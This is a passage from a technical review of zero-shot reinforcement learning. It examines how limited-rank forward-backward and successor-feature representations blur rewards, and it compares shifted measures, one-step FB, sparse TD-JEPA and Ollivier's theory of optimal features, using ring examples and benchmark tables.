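The formula correctly gives zero loss for a constant leftover. If the leftover stays between −0.01 and 0.01, the agent on the ring loses at most 0.4, even though ε may be 38. The formula is of little help for isolated goals. For one goal, it allows a loss of up to 19.6, but the true loss is zero. For goals in states 0 and 4, it allows up to 21.7, and the agent loses 19 if it starts on one of them.

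### Is the successor measure close to low rank?

At the values of d that people use, how much the agent can lose depends heavily on how fast the error falls as d grows. Touati and colleagues argued in their 2023 benchmark paper that M is better suited to low-rank approximation than one-step transitions are. In *Shift Before You Learn*, Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025) argue that M is close to low rank only after one drops its first few steps. They call the result the shifted successor measure. For a shift of k steps, it is P^k M, where P is the policy's transition matrix.

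We can show both on the ring with a reference policy that stays put with probability 1/2 and moves left or right with probability 1/4 each. An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. For the symmetric matrices here, the best rank-d approximation in squared error keeps only the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

| Number of patterns | One-step transitions P | M | M shifted by one step |
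|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 8.80 | 8.21 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3.48 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.31 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Touati and colleagues are right if the measure is total squared error. The top three patterns account for 61 per cent of the sum of squares in P and 94 per cent in M, because summing over many steps amplifies the slow patterns far more than the fast ones. The shift raises the 94 per cent to 97 per cent.

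But the eigenvalues of M never fall below 1, because M counts the present state as a visit. This adds an identity matrix, which contributes equally to all twelve patterns. Dubail and colleagues prove more generally that every singular value of M (for the symmetric matrices here, the size of an eigenvalue) is at least 1/(1 + γ), however many states there are. The many small values matter because they want an approximation that is accurate from every starting point, not only in total. Under the reference policy, the agent makes 4.51 discounted visits to the state it starts in. The approximation with five patterns gives 3.71, an error of 18 per cent. After a shift of one step, the true count is 3.70 and the approximation is 3.47, an error of 6 per cent.

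The first step of the shift loses nothing useful, since it only starts the count at the next state instead of the present one, as Touati and colleagues' version of FB already does. Every further step removes information that could matter, since the agent's scores then ignore rewards it collects soon.

In return, larger shifts can greatly reduce the effective rank. Dubail and colleagues explain this with a random walk through four rooms joined by narrow doors. The walker's starting position within a room stops affecting where it is likely to be long before its starting room does. If the states inside each room are well connected, a shift proportional to log n, where n is the number of states, makes a rank-4 approximation accurate. The effect of the starting room takes time proportional to n log n to fade. Under suitable conditions, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy also grows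 roughly in proportion to n instead of n².

Shifts were tested in a maze with 104 states and four actions. The agent used a limited-rank approximation to choose the action with the highest value under a uniformly random policy. When the successor measure was computed exactly, a shift made the agent reach its goal more often, and the gain was clearest when stopping within two steps of the goal also counted as a success. When the agent had to learn the shifted measure from data, large shifts made it do worse, because distant events are harder to estimate. At rank 40, a shift of three steps consistently gave the best results.

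FB agents show a similar loss of precision near the goal. In Touati and Ollivier's discrete maze, performance dropped at d = 25, and the agent often stopped right next to its goal. It received no reward for stopping there, because the reward was non-zero only at the exact goal state.

Dubail and colleagues analyse one fixed policy at a time, but FB needs a single B for all of its policies, so their result does not carry over directly. A policy on the ring that always stays put has M equal to 20 times the identity. Its eigenvalues are all 20, and no shift changes them. For a policy that walks to a goal and stays there, a shift of six steps gives a matrix of rank 1, with 20 in every row of the goal's column and zeros elsewhere. But each of the twelve goals has its 20s in a different column, so a shared B still needs all twelve dimensions to fit them, and all twelve matter equally. The fast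 decay in the table is for a policy that wanders at random, and the decay is much weaker for the goal-directed policies that the agent is supposed to learn.

### Fixing the policy

Zheng and colleagues identify a further problem, unrelated to rank, in the circular definition of F. Ordinary value estimation for a fixed policy converges because each update brings any two estimates closer together by a factor of γ. They prove that the FB update lacks this property. Rotating F and B together leaves their product unchanged but may change the policy for a given z, so an update can separate two estimates that had zero distance between them. The standard proof of convergence therefore fails, though they stress that FB may still converge for some other reason.

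Their alternative, one-step FB, removes the loop by learning the successor measure of only the policy that collected the data. F no longer takes z as an input, and the next action in the training loss comes from the data instead of from π_z. The agent computes the task vector as before and takes the action that maximises F(s, a) · z_r. This score estimates the reward the agent would collect if it took action a and then followed the data-collecting policy from then on.

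The convergence comparison used an environment with three states and three actions, in which the agent's first move decides where it ends up. After 100,000 training steps, FB still had an error of 4 × 10⁻² in its estimate of M/ρ. All the errors of one-step FB fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps, which is the basis for the claim that its errors are 100,000 times smaller. Changing the learning rate, the form of the networks or the softness of the policy did not remove FB's errors, and the results were similar in a ring of five states.

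Both agents had d = 9, the number of state-action pairs, so the experiment tests whether training converges, not how much a limited rank reduces performance. FB also had to fit the successor measures of a family of changing policies, whereas one-step FB had to fit a single known matrix. Zheng and colleagues compared FB's values with the optimal ones. Unsurprisingly, the result shows that one-step FB's task is much easier. More importantly, it shows that FB's training can stall even when an exact solution exists.

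The benchmark results are better evidence of practical value. Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on ten domains with simulated robots, two with camera images as input. One-step FB did better on eight domains and worse on two. The abstract reports an average gain of 24 per cent, while the results section reports a factor of 1.4. Averaging the ten ratios of reported scores gives 1.43. Much of that gain comes from a four-legged robot, where the score rose from 246 to 645, and a robot arm, where it rose from 10 to 22. Without these two, the average ratio is 1.18. On the four-legged robot, FB scored lower than all six other methods in the comparison, so the large gain there may be due as much to a weak baseline as to the new method.

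Zheng and colleagues also varied d between 25 and 512 for one-step FB on four domains. Performance depended strongly on d but did not consistently improve as d increased, so the rank limit was not the only thing limiting the agent in these tests.

Unlike standard FB, one-step FB does not guarantee an optimal policy even when the factorisation is exact. Suppose the random reference policy collects the data on the ring, and the agent uses all twelve features. State 0 has a reward of 1, and states 5, 6 and 7 have a reward of 0.5 each. The best policy goes to state 0 from everywhere and earns 17.15 from state 3. One-step FB, however, scores actions by the reward a random walker would collect afterwards. A random walker soon strays from a single rewarded state but tends to remain among three neighbouring ones, so the agent in state 3 moves towards state 6 and earns 9.03. It makes the same mistake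 in states 4 to 9. Standard FB with an exact factorisation would choose correctly in all of these states.

The random walker's values are enough to reach a single goal on the ring, because they rise steadily towards it. This may be why one improvement step does well on many benchmarks. It is likely to fail where the agent gets a reward only if it acts carefully for many steps in a row.

### Searching for a better task vector

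Part of the loss from a limited rank is avoidable without retraining, because the agent may already have a better policy for the real reward than the one z_r selects. With goals in states 0 and 4, the two-feature agent earned only 0.95 from state 5. If the user sets z to the features of state 4, the same agent earns 19.00, the best possible value. A user who can run the agent could therefore try several task vectors and keep the one that collects the most reward.

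This search needs real rewards from trial runs or a simulator, because the agent can predict only how well π_z does on the projected reward. That prediction is F(s, a, z) · z_r, and z = z_r already maximises it. Using real rewards means the agent is no longer zero-shot in the strict sense.

It also cannot find a policy that the agent never learned. If state 0 has a reward of 1 and state 1 has a penalty of 50, the best policy from state 3 takes the long way round to state 0 and earns 12.60. Every policy of the two-feature agent takes the shorter way to its destination, so no fixed task vector leads it from state 3 to state 0 without crossing state 1. Further training can add such behaviour. Zheng and colleagues continued training from the zero-shot policy on two tasks with real rewards, and report that starting from one-step FB was 2.25 times as sample-efficient as starting from scratch.

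## What kinds of reward does training keep first?

A task vector can express only the reward patterns that B contains, so those patterns limit what the agent can do later. The training loss measures only how well F · B fits M, not how useful a reward might be. For a single policy, the best fit of rank d keeps the reward patterns that lead to the largest values, and these usually change slowly along the agent's paths.

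### Why slowly changing rewards come first

For a single policy, M has one row per starting state. The singular value decomposition splits M into a sum of layers, each of which pairs a reward pattern with the value function it produces. A layer's singular value is the root-mean-square size of its value function over the data, divided by that of its reward pattern. The reward patterns in different layers are uncorrelated over the data, and so are the value functions.

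Leaving out a layer adds the square of its singular value to the average squared error of F · B. The best rank-d fit therefore keeps the d layers with the largest singular values (the Eckart–Young theorem).

A slowly changing reward produces large values because the agent collects rewards of the same sign for many steps. For a policy that always moves right on the ring, the singular value is 20 for a constant reward, 1.97 for the cosine reward and 0.51 for the alternating reward.

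"Slowly" can be defined precisely with the Laplacian of a policy, the matrix L = I − γP, where P holds the policy's transition probabilities (some authors leave out γ). Applying L to a pattern f gives, for each state, the value of f there minus γ times its average value one step later. An eigenfunction of L is a pattern for which this difference is the same multiple of f in every state. M is the inverse of L, so they share eigenfunctions, and those with the smallest eigenvalues for L have the largest for M. If P is symmetric and the data are uniform, as for the random walker in the previous section, these eigenfunctions are also the reward patterns of the singular value decomposition.

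Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, give a formula that shows what the eigenvalues measure. Suppose that ρ is the policy's long-run distribution over states and that f has an average square of 1. Then

E_ρ[ f · L f ] = (1 − γ) + (γ/2) E[ (f(s) − f(s₁))² ]

where s₁ is the state after s. For an eigenfunction, the left side is its eigenvalue. Only the last term differs between patterns, and it depends on the average squared jump in f from one step to the next. For the random walker on the ring, which stays put half the time, a single wave has an average squared jump of 0.134. Its eigenvalue is 0.05 + 0.475 × 0.134 = 0.114 in L, and so 8.8 in M. The alternating pattern has an average squared jump of 2 and an eigenvalue of 1 in both.

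The fit loses "checkerboard" rewards first, as Blier and colleagues say, but their description of the lost patterns as those with small singular values in P is not quite right. If the walker never stands still, the alternating pattern flips its sign at every step. Its singular value in P is then 1, as large as any, but its eigenvalue in M is the smallest.

### Smooth along paths, not on the map

A pattern is smooth in this sense if it has similar values in states the agent quickly reaches from one another. States that look alike or are close together on a map can still have very different values.

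If we add a wall to the ring between states 11 and 0, and the random walker stays where it is whenever it bumps into the wall, it needs at least 11 steps to get between these two states, even though they are still neighbours on the map. The slowest pattern after the constant falls steadily from 0.99 in state 0 to −0.99 in state 11, so its largest jump on the map is across the wall. The walker never makes that jump, and the pattern's eigenvalue in M is 15.1, well above the 8.8 of the single wave on the open ring.

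Touati and Ollivier found the same kind of structure in trained agents. When they plotted the vectors F and B in two dimensions, states on opposite sides of a maze wall lay far apart. In a maze with four rooms, the plots showed the rooms and the doors between them.

### One goal at ranks 1, 3 and 5

Suppose B consists of the top d patterns for the random walker on the open ring, and the user asks for a reward of 1 in state 0 only. The nonconstant waves, except the alternating pattern, come in pairs with equal eigenvalues, so ranks 1, 3 and 5 don't split a pair.

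With d = 1, B contains only the constant, so the projected reward is 1/12 everywhere and every action gets the same score. This constant pattern accounts for 67 per cent of the sum of squares in M but does not help choose actions. Its share grows as the discount factor approaches 1. Blier and colleagues discuss relative temporal-difference learning for that case, a variant of training related to subtracting the long-run distribution from M.

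With d = 3, B also contains the cosine and the sine. The projected reward is now a broad hill, with values of 0.25 at the goal, 0.23 one step away, 0 four steps away and −0.08 opposite the goal. With d = 5, the hill is taller and narrower, with values of 0.42 at the goal, 0.31 one step away and 0.08 two steps away. Farther out, the projected reward dips into a shallow trough, then rises to 0.08 opposite the goal.

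An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action reaches the goal and stays there at both d = 3 and d = 5. But blurring weakens its preference for the last step much more than its preference for earlier ones. In state 3, moving towards the goal is worth 0.86 more than waiting one step first. In the agent's scores, the difference is only 18 per cent of that at d = 3 and 53 per cent at d = 5. In state 1, where the next step reaches the goal, the true difference is 0.95, and the difference in the scores is only 2 per cent of that at d = 3 and 11 per cent at d = 5. A small error in the networks could reverse such a weak preference.

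### From the best fit to what training finds

The Eckart–Young theorem describes the best fit for one policy but does not guarantee that training finds it. Blier and colleagues worked out where training can settle when the policy is fixed and a table stores F and B for every state. They consider two consistency rules for M. The forward rule, M = I + γPM, adds a first step to known paths, and the backward rule, M = I + γMP, adds a last step. Either rule can train either map.

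| Rule for F | Rule for B | Where training can settle |
|---|---|---|
| forward | backward | on singular patterns of M |
| forward | forward | on any set of patterns that M turns into combinations of each other |
| backward | backward | on the corresponding sets of probability distributions |
| backward | forward | on any features at all, if ρ is the policy's long-run distribution |

The FB loss uses the forward rule for both maps, so under Blier and colleagues' result, FB could settle on the wrong patterns. On the ring with d = 3, for example, it could keep the alternating pattern and the fastest pair of waves, and drop the slow ones.

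A direct calculation for the random walker, not taken from a published source, suggests that training would not stay there. Suppose that one feature holds a pattern with eigenvalue m in M, and that a pattern with eigenvalue m' is missing. Add a tiny amount of the missing pattern to that feature, f in F and b in B. If B is normalised and the learning steps are small, the two amounts change in proportion to

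change in f = b − f/m'

change in b = f − m b

Both amounts shrink to zero if m is larger than m' and grow if m' is larger. A missing slow pattern therefore displaces a faster one, and only the selection with the largest eigenvalues is stable. The calculation assumes symmetric transitions, a fixed policy and no slowly updated copies of the networks, so it makes the preference for slow patterns plausible in FB but does not prove it.

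The larger gap between theory and practice is that FB's shared B cannot, in general, match every policy's singular value decomposition at once, as Touati and Ollivier point out. For the twelve ring policies that each walk to one goal and stay there, stacking the twelve tables M into one tall table and decomposing it gives the best shared B. By symmetry, the resulting patterns are again waves around the ring.

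The constant and the single wave still come first, but only by a small margin. These top three patterns account for 29 per cent of the sum of squares, compared with 94 per cent for the random walker and 25 per cent for an even split among all twelve. The order no longer runs from slow to fast, because the wave with three peaks takes the next two places, slightly ahead of the wave with two.

The preference is so weak because the agent stands still most of the time under these policies, and even a sharp reward stays constant while the agent isn't moving.

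Based on the spectral argument, Touati and Ollivier write that F and B will "presumably" learn spatially smooth rewards first, and that local details may blur. Their experiments offer some evidence for this.

### What happens when d changes

The clearest case is the drop in performance at d = 25 in the Discrete Maze, an 11 × 11 grid with four rooms, where the agent often stopped beside its goal. Each agent's score was the discounted reward it earned as a share of the best possible, averaged over starting states. Maps of the agent's scores were visibly more blurred around the goal at d = 25 than at d = 75.

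Twenty-five features might be too few. Ignoring the walls, 25 waves on a square allow roughly five in each direction, so the finest detail is about two cells wide. With 75 features, it is little more than one cell wide.

Two features of the test made blurring especially harmful. First, Touati and Ollivier counted any position within a set distance of the goal as a success in the other three environments, but not in Discrete Maze. Second, the agent in Discrete Maze chose actions at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scores, so it did not always take the highest-scoring one. If the ring agent used this rule with z = B(0), it would step from state 1 to its goal 48 per cent of the time at d = 3, 77 per cent at d = 5, and almost always at full rank. The drop at d = 25 therefore reflects both the blurred scores and a rule that is sensitive to small differences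 between them.

Touati and Ollivier tested ranks such as 100 and 200 and found the same rise with d on FetchReach, a simulated robot arm, as on Ms. Pacman. In FetchReach, B received only the gripper's position, so the features had to cover functions of three numbers. In Ms. Pacman, some of the difference may be due to training rather than rank, because the agent with d = 100 used a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.0005 and trained for 200 epochs instead of the usual 800.

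In more recent tests, neither the agents on Cetin and colleagues' robot arm nor one-step FB improved steadily as d grew. Additional features help only if the task depends on the faster patterns they add and the networks can learn them.

The number of features needed for fine detail also grows quickly with the dimension of the space. Blier and colleagues use Weyl's law, a result about the Laplacian, to argue that M has few large eigenvalues and many small ones in a wide range of continuous environments with random motion. In n dimensions, the number of Laplacian eigenvalues up to k grows like k^(n/2). The eigenvalue of a wave grows with the inverse square of its wavelength, so halving the size of the finest detail takes 2^n times as many features. That is 4 times as many for a position in a maze, 8 times as many for the gripper, and 131,072 times as many for a robot that could move freely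 through 17 dimensions. Increasing d from 50 to 512 therefore sharpens a maze considerably but barely affects the resolution of a full robot state.

### Does a sparser B sharpen the reward?

In *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026) tried to sharpen the projected reward without adding features. They started from TD-JEPA, a successor-feature method that learns features by predicting their future values. Its "task encoder" has 50 outputs and serves as B. Regression on 10,000 labelled states gives the task vector and, from it, an "inferred reward", which estimates the projected reward up to scale.

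In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. Nakshbandi and colleagues found that the inferred reward of standard TD-JEPA stayed high across nearly the whole room that contained the goal. In one example episode, the robot reached the area around the goal, doubled back and ran out of time, much like the Discrete Maze agent that stopped beside its goal. In other episodes, it circled near the start and never made progress. Blurred local detail does not easily explain the circling, because slow patterns should still point the robot towards a distant goal.

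They attribute this to regression giving some weight to all 50 features, though few of them relate to any one reward. When fewer than 1 per cent of a task's transitions carry a reward, irrelevant features can correlate by chance with the few rewarded states and add noise elsewhere.

The training loss therefore has an added penalty, which scales each state's feature vector to length √50 and then sums the absolute values of its entries. The sum ranges from 7.1, if a single entry is nonzero, to 50, if all entries have the same size. Because the length is fixed, training can lower the penalty only by concentrating the vector in fewer entries, not by shrinking it.

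The table shows average returns for the first four domains and percentage success rates for the others. "Stitch" means the agent must combine pieces of separate recorded paths, and "explore" means the data come from low-quality but wide-ranging movement.

| Domain | TD-JEPA | Sparse-TD-JEPA | FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 785 | 814 | 812 |
| Cheetah | 689 | 720 | 673 |
| Quadruped | 691 | 801 | 596 |
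| Point mass | 479 | 523 | 513 |
| AntMaze, medium, navigate | 70.4 | 85.4 | 73.0 |
| AntMaze, large, navigate | 57.2 | 70.6 | 36.8 |
| AntMaze, medium, stitch | 61.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| AntMaze, large, stitch | 40.6 | 55.6 | 49.8 |
| AntMaze, medium, explore | 20.2 | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| Scene | 38.4 | 43.4 | 12.8 |
| Puzzle | 15.6 | 22.0 | 4.8 |
| One cube | 34.2 | 46.0 | 49.6 |
| Two cubes | 3.6 | 6.4 | 2.6 |

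The sparse version averaged higher than TD-JEPA in all 13 domains and had the highest average of all nine methods in nine of them. It scored far below the best method on the two cube domains and on the explore data, where FB scored nearly twice as high.

For each method and random seed, Nakshbandi and colleagues kept the hyperparameters with the best final evaluation score. On the maze, puzzle and cube domains, each score came from 50 trials. Choosing the best of four equally good settings from such scores can inflate a success rate near 50 per cent by up to about 7 points. All methods benefit from this, but the sparse version could benefit more because it has an extra coefficient to set. The consistent direction of the gains is therefore better evidence than their exact size.

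Their explanation for the gains is weaker. Nakshbandi and colleagues prove that rotating the features leaves the inferred reward unchanged, because regression gives the same closest reward whichever axes describe the span. Concentrating the same features in fewer entries therefore doesn't change the inferred reward by itself. The penalty can sharpen the inferred reward only if it leads training to a different span.

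Their test with more labelled states also counts against chance correlations as the explanation for the difference between the sparse and standard versions. Such noise should shrink tenfold with ten times as many labels, but the difference stayed roughly constant as they increased the number of labels from 10,000 to the full dataset. They conclude that the penalty changes what the features can represent.

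The researchers measured how informative the inferred reward was by how well it tracked the straight-line distance to the goal, or the true reward in the four domains with returns. The sparse version did significantly better in six of nine domains across nearly all label counts. But straight-line distance in a maze passes through walls, so features that are smooth along paths should not track it. Improvements in the measure also don't closely match the gains in performance. On the large navigation maze, the success rate rose by 13.4 points without a significant improvement in the measure. On the puzzle, it rose by 6.4 points although both versions' inferred rewards were almost unrelated to distance.

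A sharper reward can lead to worse behaviour. The sparsest normalised features for the ring with d = 4 divide it into four blocks of three states, with one nonzero feature per block. If states 11, 0 and 1 form a block, a reward in state 0 becomes 1/3 in each of those states and 0 everywhere else. This reward has much more contrast than the broad hill at d = 3, but an agent that reaches state 1 gains nothing more by moving to state 0. With the broad hill, the agent still goes all the way to state 0.

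Nakshbandi and colleagues kept the task encoder at 50 features throughout, so they did not test whether a larger encoder without the penalty would do as well.

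## Which features would serve unknown rewards best, and do learned ones come close?

Training tends to keep the reward patterns that produce large values. But an agent chooses by comparing actions, and a pattern can produce large values that don't differ between actions. Touati and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a precise link between features and performance on later tasks was still lacking. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) derives such a link for agents that stay close to a reference policy.

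### Three models of an unknown reward

Ollivier puts rewards on state-action pairs and counts visits from time 0. The reference policy π₀ stands for whatever policy explored the environment, and ρ is the long-run share of time it spends on each pair. The reward that a user will later ask for is unknown, so Ollivier averages over three random models of it:

- Gaussian noise: every pair gets an independent random reward with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ.
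- One random goal: a single pair, picked at random from the data, has a reward of 1/ρ, and all other pairs have none.
- Scattered rewards: a random number of such goals, each multiplied by a random weight that can be negative.

The factor 1/ρ keeps goals meaningful in a continuous space, where a policy with some randomness almost never hits an exact state. It also makes rewards larger where data are sparse, which is itself a prior assumption about rewards. None of the models is biased toward smooth rewards, so any bias toward slow patterns in the result comes from the environment and the reference policy.

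Ollivier calls it surprising that all three models lead to the same best features. The proof makes this less surprising, because the expected gain depends on the reward only through the average product of the rewards at any two state-action pairs. For the Gaussian and single-goal models, this average is 1/ρ if the two pairs are the same and 0 otherwise. Scattered rewards rescale it and add a constant, but the constant does not affect which features are best.

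### What a small change of policy can gain

At every step the agent incurs a penalty of T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much its action probabilities differ from those of π₀. A large T keeps the agent close to π₀. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset often include such a penalty because the data contain little information about unusual behaviour.

The agent projects the reward onto its features and computes Q̂, the Q-function of π₀ for the projected reward. It then shifts probability towards the better actions:

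π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp(Q̂(s, a)/T)

Let A be the true advantages under π₀ and Â the advantages according to Q̂. When T is large, the net gain over π₀ follows in three steps, with averages over ρ:

1. The shift raises the discounted reward by E[A Â] / (T(1 − γ)).
2. The penalty costs E[Â²] / (2T(1 − γ)).
3. The difference is (E[A²] − E[(A − Â)²]) / (2T(1 − γ)), up to an error of order 1/T².

The loss from poor features is therefore the average squared error in the advantages. An error in Q̂ that is the same for every action in a state does not add to this loss.

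### The advantage kernel

For a fixed policy, the advantages are a linear function of the reward, so their average square is a quadratic one. The matrix of that quadratic function is the advantage kernel, K:

1. The Q-function of π₀ is Q = M r, where M is the successor measure of π₀ between state-action pairs.
2. Subtracting each state's average over actions gives the advantages, A = Q − V, where V(s) = Σ_a π₀(a|s) Q(s, a).
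3. Since V is an average of Q, E[A²] = E[Q²] − E[V²].
4. Written out in r, this is E[A²] = rᵀ K r, with K = Mᵀ (R − Πᵀ R_S Π) M.

Here R is the diagonal matrix of the long-run frequencies of the state-action pairs, and R_S is the same for the states. Π averages over actions, so V = Π Q.

A reward's score is E[A²]/E[r²], which measures how large its advantages are relative to the reward itself. For d normalised features, the average gain is the sum of the features' scores, divided by 2T(1 − γ). (Ollivier's theorem omits the 2 that appears in its proof, but this does not change which features are best.) The best features are therefore the d uncorrelated rewards with the highest scores.

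A constant reward gives no action an advantage over any other, so its score is zero, even though it is the leading pattern in the random walker's M.

The extra constant in the scattered model does no harm because the best features all average to zero over the data. It could harm an agent whose features contain part of the constant. For example, if a feature is 1 on one half of the ring and 0 on the other, projection turns a reward that is equally high everywhere into a preference for the first half.

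### From slow patterns to fast ones

In a deterministic environment, the action fixes the next state, and the scores take a simpler form. Let P Q be the average of Q one step later. It equals V at the next state, and next states have the same long-run distribution as present ones, so E[V²] = E[(P Q)²]. The Bellman equation, Q = r + γ P Q, gives P Q = (Q − r)/γ. Substituting this into E[A²] = E[Q²] − E[(P Q)²] yields

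γ² E[A²] = 2 E[r Q] − E[r²] − (1 − γ²) E[Q²]

The term E[r²] is the same for all normalised rewards. Since Q = M r, the best features are the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues of

M + M* − (1 − γ²) M* M

M is the inverse of the Laplacian L, and M* is the time-reversed M, which counts visits backwards along the policy's paths. The first two terms are larger for patterns that last, and the third reduces the sum for patterns whose values are large everywhere. For the constant reward on the ring, the sum is 20 + 20 − 0.0975 × 400 = 1, the lowest possible eigenvalue.

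As γ approaches 1, the third term vanishes and the best features are the eigenfunctions of M + M* with the largest eigenvalues, which vary slowly over long distances. At γ = 0, the agent collects only one reward, so it only needs to compare actions within a state. The best features are then the eigenfunctions of P*P with the smallest eigenvalues, which are patterns that π₀ averages away in one step. Ollivier notes that this result requires rewards that depend on the action, because a reward that depends only on the state makes every action in that state equally good at γ = 0.

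The same proof applies if the unknown rewards depend only on the state. On the ring, direct calculation for the random walker then gives every wave the score

γ² (1 − p²) / (1 − γp)²

where p is the wave's eigenvalue in P, the share of it that survives one step on average.

| Pattern on the ring | p | Eigenvalue in M, γ = 0.95 | Score, γ = 0.95 | Score, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
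| one peak | 0.93 | 8.80 | 9.05 | 0.11 |
| two peaks | 0.75 | 3.48 | 4.78 | 0.28 |
| three peaks | 0.50 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| four peaks | 0.25 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 0.31 |
| five peaks | 0.07 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.27 |
| alternating | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

At γ = 0.95, the features rank in the same order as they do in M, except for the constant feature. With three features, the best fit to M uses one on the constant and captures 47 per cent of the total score, while the best choice captures 60 per cent. An agent with 50 features would lose much less by using one on the constant.

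The score is highest at p = γ, so the best pattern fades at the same rate as the discount rather than as slowly as possible. On a ring of 100 states with γ = 0.95, the wave with seven peaks has the highest score, 9.25. The wave with one peak has the lowest score of the nonconstant patterns, 0.69, even though only the constant pattern has a larger eigenvalue in M.

Yet the single wave is better for an agent that may depart freely from the random walker, because the wave's cosine and sine are enough for the agent to reach every goal. With the seven-peak pair, an agent that acts optimally for the projected reward stops at the nearest peak and reaches its goal from only 15 of the 100 states. Ollivier's result holds for small departures from π₀, where a gentle slope towards a distant goal barely improves the return. Ollivier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the approximation extends in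 practice.

### Why the average Bellman error cannot rank features

The Bellman error is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation when an estimate Q̂ takes the place of Q. It might seem a natural test of features, but Ollivier proves that it is uninformative under the Gaussian and single-goal models. Q̂ satisfies the Bellman equation exactly for the projected reward. Its error for the real reward is therefore just the leftover, r − r_B, where r_B is the projected reward. These models spread the reward evenly over all dimensions, so the expected squared leftover is the number of dimensions that the features miss:

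number of state-action pairs − d

For state rewards on the ring, the expected squared error is 12 − d, where d is the number of features. An agent with the one-peak pair of waves and an agent with the five-peak pair therefore both have an expected squared error of 10, although the scores of their features add up to 18.1 for the one-peak pair and 2.05 for the five-peak pair.

Ollivier's proof also covers standard successor features, where each task vector has its own policy. Even someone with access to the later rewards could not find good features by minimising this average error. But the result depends on the rewards having no structure. If all tasks came from a known family, features that span the family would bring the error to zero.

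Temporal-difference learning, the usual way to train Q-functions, reduces Bellman errors in practice but does not minimise their average square. In some cases it minimises another measure of the error in Q. For γ close to 1, that measure equals the squared Bellman error plus the squared advantage error, up to a factor of 2. Ollivier suggests that this mismatch "might be a blessing".

### How far Laplacian features and B are from the best

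Laplacian features are the eigenfunctions of L + L* with the smallest eigenvalues. In the simplest case, with deterministic moves and γ close to 1, the best features are the eigenfunctions of L⁻¹ + (L⁻¹)* with the largest eigenvalues. The two agree if the reference policy is reversible, meaning it makes each transition as often as its reverse. In general they differ, because adding the time-reversed L* to L and then inverting is not the same as inverting each and then adding.

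A robot is never reversible in this sense. Its state includes its velocity, and it would have to reverse that velocity in a single action to undo a step.

The ring shows how large the difference can be. If the walker moves right nine times in ten and otherwise stays put, the Laplacian still ranks the waves from slow to fast. But their scores at γ = 0.95 all lie between 0.104 and 0.105, and the alternating pattern scores slightly higher than the rest. The scores are close because staying put only delays the walker's trip around the whole ring by one step.

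The backward embedding B also differs from the best features, because it helps F · B reproduce M, including the parts of M that do not depend on the present action. Ollivier describes the best features as closer to those of the symmetric part of F · B. B also has to fit the successor measures of many policies, whereas the theory covers only π₀. Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the best features, but suggests that their similarity to FB and Laplacian features may explain why those two did best in the 2023 benchmark.

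### The 2023 benchmark

Touati and colleagues compared FB with ten sources of features for successor features. They used 13 tasks in four simulated environments: reaching goals in a maze, and four tasks each for a two-legged walker, a running robot called Cheetah and a four-legged robot. The training data came from three exploration methods, and they trained every combination with ten random seeds.

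The table marks the environments where Touati and colleagues reported good performance. It leaves out the four-legged robot, on which many methods, including an untrained network, did well.

| Source of features | What training aims at | Maze | Walker and Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | nothing | | |
| Autoencoder | reconstruct the state | | |
| Inverse model | predict the action between two states | | yes |
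| Transition model | predict the next state | | yes |
| Latent transition model | predict the features of the next state | | |
| APS | make different policies visit different features | | |
| Laplacian | change little in one step, with uncorrelated features | yes | yes |
| Low-rank P | approximate one-step transitions | yes | |
| Contrastive | tell nearby states on a path from random ones | | |
| Low-rank M | approximate M for the data-collecting policy | | yes |
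| FB | approximate M for many policies | yes | yes |

Each score is a percentage of what TD3, a standard algorithm, achieved when trained on the same data with the task's rewards. FB averaged 81 per cent and Laplacian features 74 per cent. The 85 per cent in the abstract is FB's result on the best of the three datasets. No other method did consistently well across tasks and datasets.

These results are consistent with Ollivier's explanation but do not test it, because the best features had not yet been derived and so were not among the eleven methods. Low-rank M is closer to the theory than FB because it models only the exploration policy, but it was not among the successful methods in the maze. On Walker and Cheetah, features from models that only predict the next state or the last action also did well, although their training does not favour large advantages.

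### TD-JEPA

TD-JEPA trains two encoders, one for the state and one for the task, and two predictors. One predictor takes the encoded state, an action and a task vector, and predicts the future output of the task encoder, much as successor features do. The other predicts the future output of the state encoder from the encoded task features. Neither subtracts the average prediction over the policy's actions, so TD-JEPA is not trained to predict advantages.

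Nakshbandi and colleagues compared it with seven established methods on 65 tasks. The first score below is the average return over four simulated-robot domains, and the second is the average success rate over nine domains with mazes, puzzles and objects.

| Method | Average return | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 591 | 14.8 |
| FB | 648 | 39.0 |
| HILP, where distances between features reflect travel times | 620 | 38.0 |
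| TD-JEPA | 661 | 38.0 |

Laplacian features, second best in 2023, had the lowest average of all the methods in both groups. FB still did well, scoring about the same as TD-JEPA. If closeness to Ollivier's features explained the 2023 ranking, Laplacian features should have done better here. Results also differed widely between domains, which the averages don't show. On tasks with a single cube, HILP reached 74 per cent, far above both FB and TD-JEPA.

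### SUAF, a method that targets advantages

*SUAF* (Tang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) turns a version of the theory into a learning method, Spectral Universal Advantage Features. The method splits an action's advantage into two parts. The immediate part is the action's reward minus the average reward in that state, which the agent can compute exactly from the given reward. Only the delayed part, which comes from later visits, needs compression.

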